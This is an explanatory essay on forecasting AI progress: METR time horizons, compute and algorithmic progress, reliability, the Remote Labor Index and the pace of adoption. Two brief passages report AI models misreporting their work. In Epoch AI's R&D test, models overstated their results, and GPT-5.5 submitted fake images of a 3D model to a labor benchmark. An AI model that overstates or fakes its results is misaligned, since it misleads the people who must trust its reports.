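Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method METR used for the version of its chart that ended in May 2026:

1. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.
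2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.
3. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times without help. The time the model takes does not count.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

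The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and α and β are constants for that model. At p = 1/2 the left-hand side is zero, so

time horizon = 2^(α/β).

METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date. The exponential trend appears only when METR plots the horizons against those dates.

A model tends to master some tasks of a given length and fail repeatedly at others, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that it has an even chance on every 27-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

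Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's 3.6, but the two end points are only roughly comparable because the tasks changed.

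### Is the measured quantity the goal?

METR (2026) acknowledges that its earlier tasks were all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job completely alone.

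The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Every task in METR's first set was scored automatically, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress was faster mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

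METR has started to test models on work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how far these abilities have come.

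The human timings are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between engineers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

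These problems are worse for long tasks because METR has few of them. In March 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned readers in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) not to take the central figure literally. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 result made that guess seem much too low to her. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, which is close to her first guess.

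Better timings would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

A more radical criticism is that the trend is almost circular. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the shape of the fitted curve nearly guarantees that a model which solves one more task will land on the trend line, and that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. The claim about the curve's shape is doubtful, because Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship between task length and difficulty bend and did not dispute the exponential growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, also found a doubling time of 4.8 months. But a horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the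 model, and that benchmark gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian's own criticism is that some doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete are harder to achieve than others. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They see no reason to expect a straight line for longer tasks either, so a future doubling could be unusually easy or unusually hard.

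Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does. If he is right, nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds one to α/β, so exponential growth in hours is linear growth in α/β. Forecasters can still use the crossing-time formula, because it requires only a threshold in hours.

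The time horizon is a closer measure of progress toward the goal in AI than the triple product was in fusion. It is a good measure for AI that writes software and a partial one for AI that runs a project or chooses what to study.

### What a misjudged threshold costs

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. To reach a year-long task, the horizon would have to grow 74-fold from 27 hours, which is 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in about September 2028.

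The threshold may be far too low, but even raising it a thousandfold would add only ten doublings, or three years, to the forecast. Errors in the human timings matter even less, since an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by about four months.

Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests how large the error might be. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the time horizon on OpenAI's own work at two to three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. If both horizons grow equally fast, AI performance on real research is only about a year behind performance on the benchmark.

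Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that they do. He used an index of AI capability to extend METR's trend and compared the result with OpenAI's internal data at a stricter 80% success rate. The extended trend was 133 times higher, a gap of seven doublings, or about two years, though some of that may come from the index he used. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. This is the more serious objection, because slower doubling lengthens the whole wait and keeps widening the gap.

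METR's doubling time has also changed, from seven months in its first results to 3.6 months now. At seven months, AI would reach the year-long task in mid-2030, and a thousandfold error would mean a delay of almost six years. The three-year figure holds only if the current pace continues.

### Algorithms and computing power

AI companies improve their models mainly by using more training compute, meaning more arithmetic operations to train a model, or by finding methods that get the same ability from fewer operations. The second way, called algorithmic progress, matters here because a company can keep a better method even if its budget stops growing.

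Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically estimated that training took more.

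Ho and colleagues had reached a compatible result from public data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). AI models score close to the maximum on most benchmarks within months or years, so the team built a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on a single scale. They then estimated how much of each AI model's gain its training compute could explain and attributed the rest to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year, halving it roughly every 4.6 months.

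Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, cites an earlier estimate of about three times a year for 2012 to 2023, covering only the first stage of training. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16 to 60 times a year. The higher figure measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls, and a company that is catching up can borrow the leader's methods.

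Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments that also use compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods help mainly at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows as models get bigger. If companies could not afford larger experiments, they would probably find fewer new methods and gain less from those they had.

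Some of the recent speed may be temporary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been increasing reinforcement learning from a very small share of their computing, and could not keep doing so once that share became sizable. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

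Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers a similar explanation for the jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model was about five times larger. A company can bring progress forward by building a larger model, but it cannot make its models five times larger every few months.

### What happens if the money stops?

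Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

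Investors have become nervous. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip-makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The building boom has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more than their businesses bring in. Yet two weeks after the November 5 fall, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but they have not yet stopped the spending.

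The effect of a freeze can be estimated with the same algebra as for fusion. Suppose that the time horizon is a power of all the money spent so far. Spending that grows from $410 billion to $740 billion in a year doubles every 14 months, and the horizon doubles 3.9 times in that period, so the power is 3.9. If spending had always grown at this rate, the total so far would equal about 1.7 years of spending at the 2026 level. With the budget frozen at that level, an m-fold improvement would take

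t = 1.7 · (m^(1/3.9) − 1) years.

| Growth in the time horizon | Years if spending keeps growing | Years if spending freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 74 times (27 hours to a working year) | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 | 8.2 |

A freeze would hardly be visible for the first few months and would delay the year-long task by about 18 months. The delay is this short because AI has recently gained so much from each doubling of spending.

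That advantage could disappear. If the horizon's growth fell back to threefold a year while spending still grew by 80%, the power would drop to 1.9. A thousandfold improvement on a frozen budget would then take nearly 70 years. The estimate also attributes all progress to four companies' spending, though much of that goes to serving customers. With flat budgets, companies would still buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and buildings every year, but if spending collapsed, as it did for fusion, they would have trouble even replacing chips that wore out.

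AI growth can depend on chip supply as well as money. In China, electricity is abundant but chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and its chips use more electricity for the same work. Even a Chinese company with unlimited funds would have to wait for chips. In the United States, the pressure comes more from finance and from opposition to new data centers.

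The shortage of data may be harder to fix with money. Companies can produce many checkable tasks for code and mathematics, but not nearly as many for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm. More chips would let a model practice such decisions more often, but would not provide feedback on which ones were right.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

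Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns relied on a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers design the next ones. AI could have a stronger feedback loop if models took over the research that improves them, and progress might then continue even if spending stopped growing. So far, there is evidence that models speed up research, but little evidence that they can lead it.

Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them. In an earlier test by Kirgis and colleagues,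 *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

Work inside the laboratories has nevertheless sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop a further one.

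This is the strongest evidence for feedback, because METR had access that outsiders lack and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find much acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The low end of METR's range also matches the roughly 1.3-times speedup that Tadepalli calculated from OpenAI's survey.

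METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so the newer model alone made them 1.8 times as fast. The task had a single number to improve, which is the kind of work AI does best.

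OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the company's agents performed unevenly. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

Large gains on some tasks can easily produce a modest gain overall. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

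1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose coding and monitoring take up 60% of a research project. If AI does them 12 times faster, the highest figure in Anthropic's staff polls, the whole project goes only 2.2 times faster. Doing them instantly would raise the speedup to 2.5 times. The bottleneck becomes the remaining work of choosing questions, waiting for experiments and judging results. Models that could invent methods as good as the one in Epoch AI's test would start to remove this bottleneck, although their experiments would still have to wait for chips.

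## AI in use: reliability, rules and slow adoption

Waymo could not sell driverless rides until its cars almost never made a serious mistake and a state had given permission. Businesses that hand work to AI also need reliability and sometimes permission, but how much they need varies greatly from job to job. A model can be ready for one use years before it is ready for another, so each use needs its own forecast.

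### From an even chance to a reliable one

At its time horizon, a model fails half the time, and few employers would accept unchecked work on those terms. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* offers a simple way to estimate what a model can do more reliably. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

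2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of one day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and one failed step ruined the whole.

An agent's horizon, H, is the length of task it completes half the time. The longest task it can do with success rate p is H · log₂(1/p). At 99%, that is about 1/70 of the horizon, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do tasks of only 23 minutes. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the length by another factor of ten. Making up for that takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or about a year at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. For driving, Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests that each nine takes 20 to 30 months.

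METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to test Ord's model. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR scores for two later models, and the gap is wider for both. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with a prediction of 30. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, compared with a prediction of 44.

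The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems even larger on real work. OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of two to three hours on the company's own research tasks, but figures from Naam imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second constant, k:

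2^(−(t/H)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the original model. When k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI models. For people k is about 0.37, so they do relatively well on very long tasks. In METR's early data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks.

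The table shows what the change does to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task, original model | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

With k at 0.6, each extra nine of reliability takes 5.5 doublings, or about 20 months. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, Ord notes, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't give 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

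An average over many tasks can also mislead an employer who needs only one kind of task done, since models reliably complete some tasks of a given length and keep failing at others. Combining easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on, even if it is constant within each task, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve like GPT-5's is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises during a task.

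The mixture helps employers, who can learn which tasks a model does well and give it only those. But they need a track record first. By the formula RAND used for cars, a model must succeed about 300 times in a row before an employer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

Zhao also tested whether a long task is just a series of short ones. A small open model got 24 steps of arithmetic right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Much of the difference came from the longer list of numbers in the instructions. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason not to trust any formula that treats a long task as a series of short ones.

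### How much reliability each use needs

The success rate an employer needs depends on what an error costs and how easily somebody can catch it. Let v be the value of a good result, c the cost of checking, m the share of failures that the check misses and D the damage from a missed failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is

p · v − c − (1 − p) · m · D.

Suppose a good result is worth $500, a check costs $50 and a missed failure does $1 million of damage. The table gives the success rate at which the employer breaks even, and the longest task on which a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach that rate under Ord's original formula. For simplicity, a good result is worth the same at every task length.

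| Check | Failures missed | Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 99.95% | 1 minute |
| Tests and a reviewer | 1 in 100 | 96% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Near-perfect automatic check | 1 in a million | 10% | 89 hours |

The model is the same in all three rows. A good check helps the employer more than several years of progress in reliability would.

| Use | Cost of a missed error | Checking | Permission in the United States |
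|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with machine-checked proofs | Usually small | Automatic and nearly perfect | None |
| Software with tests | From a minor bug to a large data leak | Tests and reviewers, before release | Usually none |
| Medicine | Injury or death, sometimes months later | A doctor, who may miss the error | Federal clearance for much diagnostic software |
| Driving | Injury or death within seconds | No time to check | State rules, with permits in California |

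In mathematics, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to follow every step of the proof. Adoption has been quick, and Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclose contributions from AI.

Medicine is closer to driving. A doctor can review a model's advice, but a careful review uses up some of the time the model saves. Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without one, and a hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right.

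### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI can do whole jobs for a paying client. It covers 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in 23 categories such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the finished human product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

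An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority of three independent verdicts decides each project. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete, including videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

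By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, twice the score of the next model, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Part of the gain came from using a second agent that played a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back. But AI could not replace the human judges, because automatic judges overrated the newer models' work by a factor of 2.5 to 3. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model.

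In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The best score had therefore doubled about every three months for a year. It can double only once more, since the maximum is 100%.

Ord's formula does not apply to this work. It implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete 74% of 11.5-hour projects, but 新智元 reports that on this index, the time a project takes a person does not predict how hard it is for AI.

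A 41% success rate can still save money because checking the work, which took the judges 11.4 minutes on average, is much faster than doing it. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. A client who tried AI first at that price and hired a freelancer after each failure would pay about $522 for the average project instead of $633. But for the median project, the client would pay $267 instead of $200. Real clients would also find checking harder than the judges did, because they would have no finished human version to compare with the AI's work.

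The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Epoch AI has tested models on some of this missing work using its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use the organization's tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on average, but partly correct work is of little use if a colleague still has to find and redo the rest. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

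### The case that institutions set the pace

Even a model that met Epoch's standard might spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and spreading those products through society. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

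Each stage has its own pace, and a faster model directly speeds up only the first. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, with transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" and the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their evidence that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools.

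They have since explained their position further but kept its core. daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes a later essay in which they argue that even with instant access to AI, adoption takes time because people have to fit it into their work.

### The evidence of fast adoption

The strongest reply is that AI has already spread faster than this account suggests. More than a billion people use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected.

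Some software work has also changed within a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months and spent about $120,000 on AI. According to Engineer's Codex (November 2026), the engineer who did most of the work thought it would once have taken a team a year or two. Rewrites suit AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

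Adoption can speed up as it moves from one profession to the next. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average engineer moved gradually from ChatGPT to its agent, Codex, which made up most of their use by December 2025. Legal, finance and recruiting staff made the same switch much faster, around April 2026. This is a best case, since OpenAI makes the product and strongly encourages its staff to use it. OpenAI also measures use by the amount of text the models produce, which favors agents because they produce a lot of text for each finished job.

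Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this evidence. In his slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan treats individuals making simple apps with AI as early adoption and places adaptation in a later stage. This makes the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can describe almost any rapid uptake as early adoption. Output per hour worked is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that it had risen 2.1% from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

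So far the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on dangerous uses and on the economy as a whole. It counts against them on software and mathematics, where checking results takes little effort and nobody needs a permit. Their claim about what will happen over decades can't be tested yet, because less than two years have passed.

### Where law slows AI

US state laws on the most advanced AI models mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These duties take staff time, but developers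 do not have to wait for a permit, as robotaxi companies do in California.

Law delays AI in fields where a regulator already controls entry, such as medicine and driving. Export controls can also interrupt access to a model. They stopped the July test of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects.

A broader law could change this quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development (Reason, November 2026). It has not become law, but any forecast of AI capability depends on whether such a law passes.

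### Capability and economic effect

The AI Futures Project states that condition explicitly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean roughly the point when an AI company would rather use AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

This is a forecast of capability, and slow adoption by institutions is a weak objection to it. An AI company can use its own model without a permit or a customer's approval, and its staff adopt new tools quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to what happens afterward in hospitals, courts and factories.

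A forecast of economic effect needs more numbers. Roughly, the saving in labor across the economy is

a · b · s

where a is the share of labor costs that goes on tasks AI can help with, b the share of that work in which employers actually use it, and s the share of the cost it saves after checking. If a is 20%, b is 25% and s is 50%, the saving is 2.5%. A perfect model that cost nothing and needed no checking would raise s to 100% and the saving to 5%. If every employer adopted the original, imperfect model instead, the saving would be 10%.
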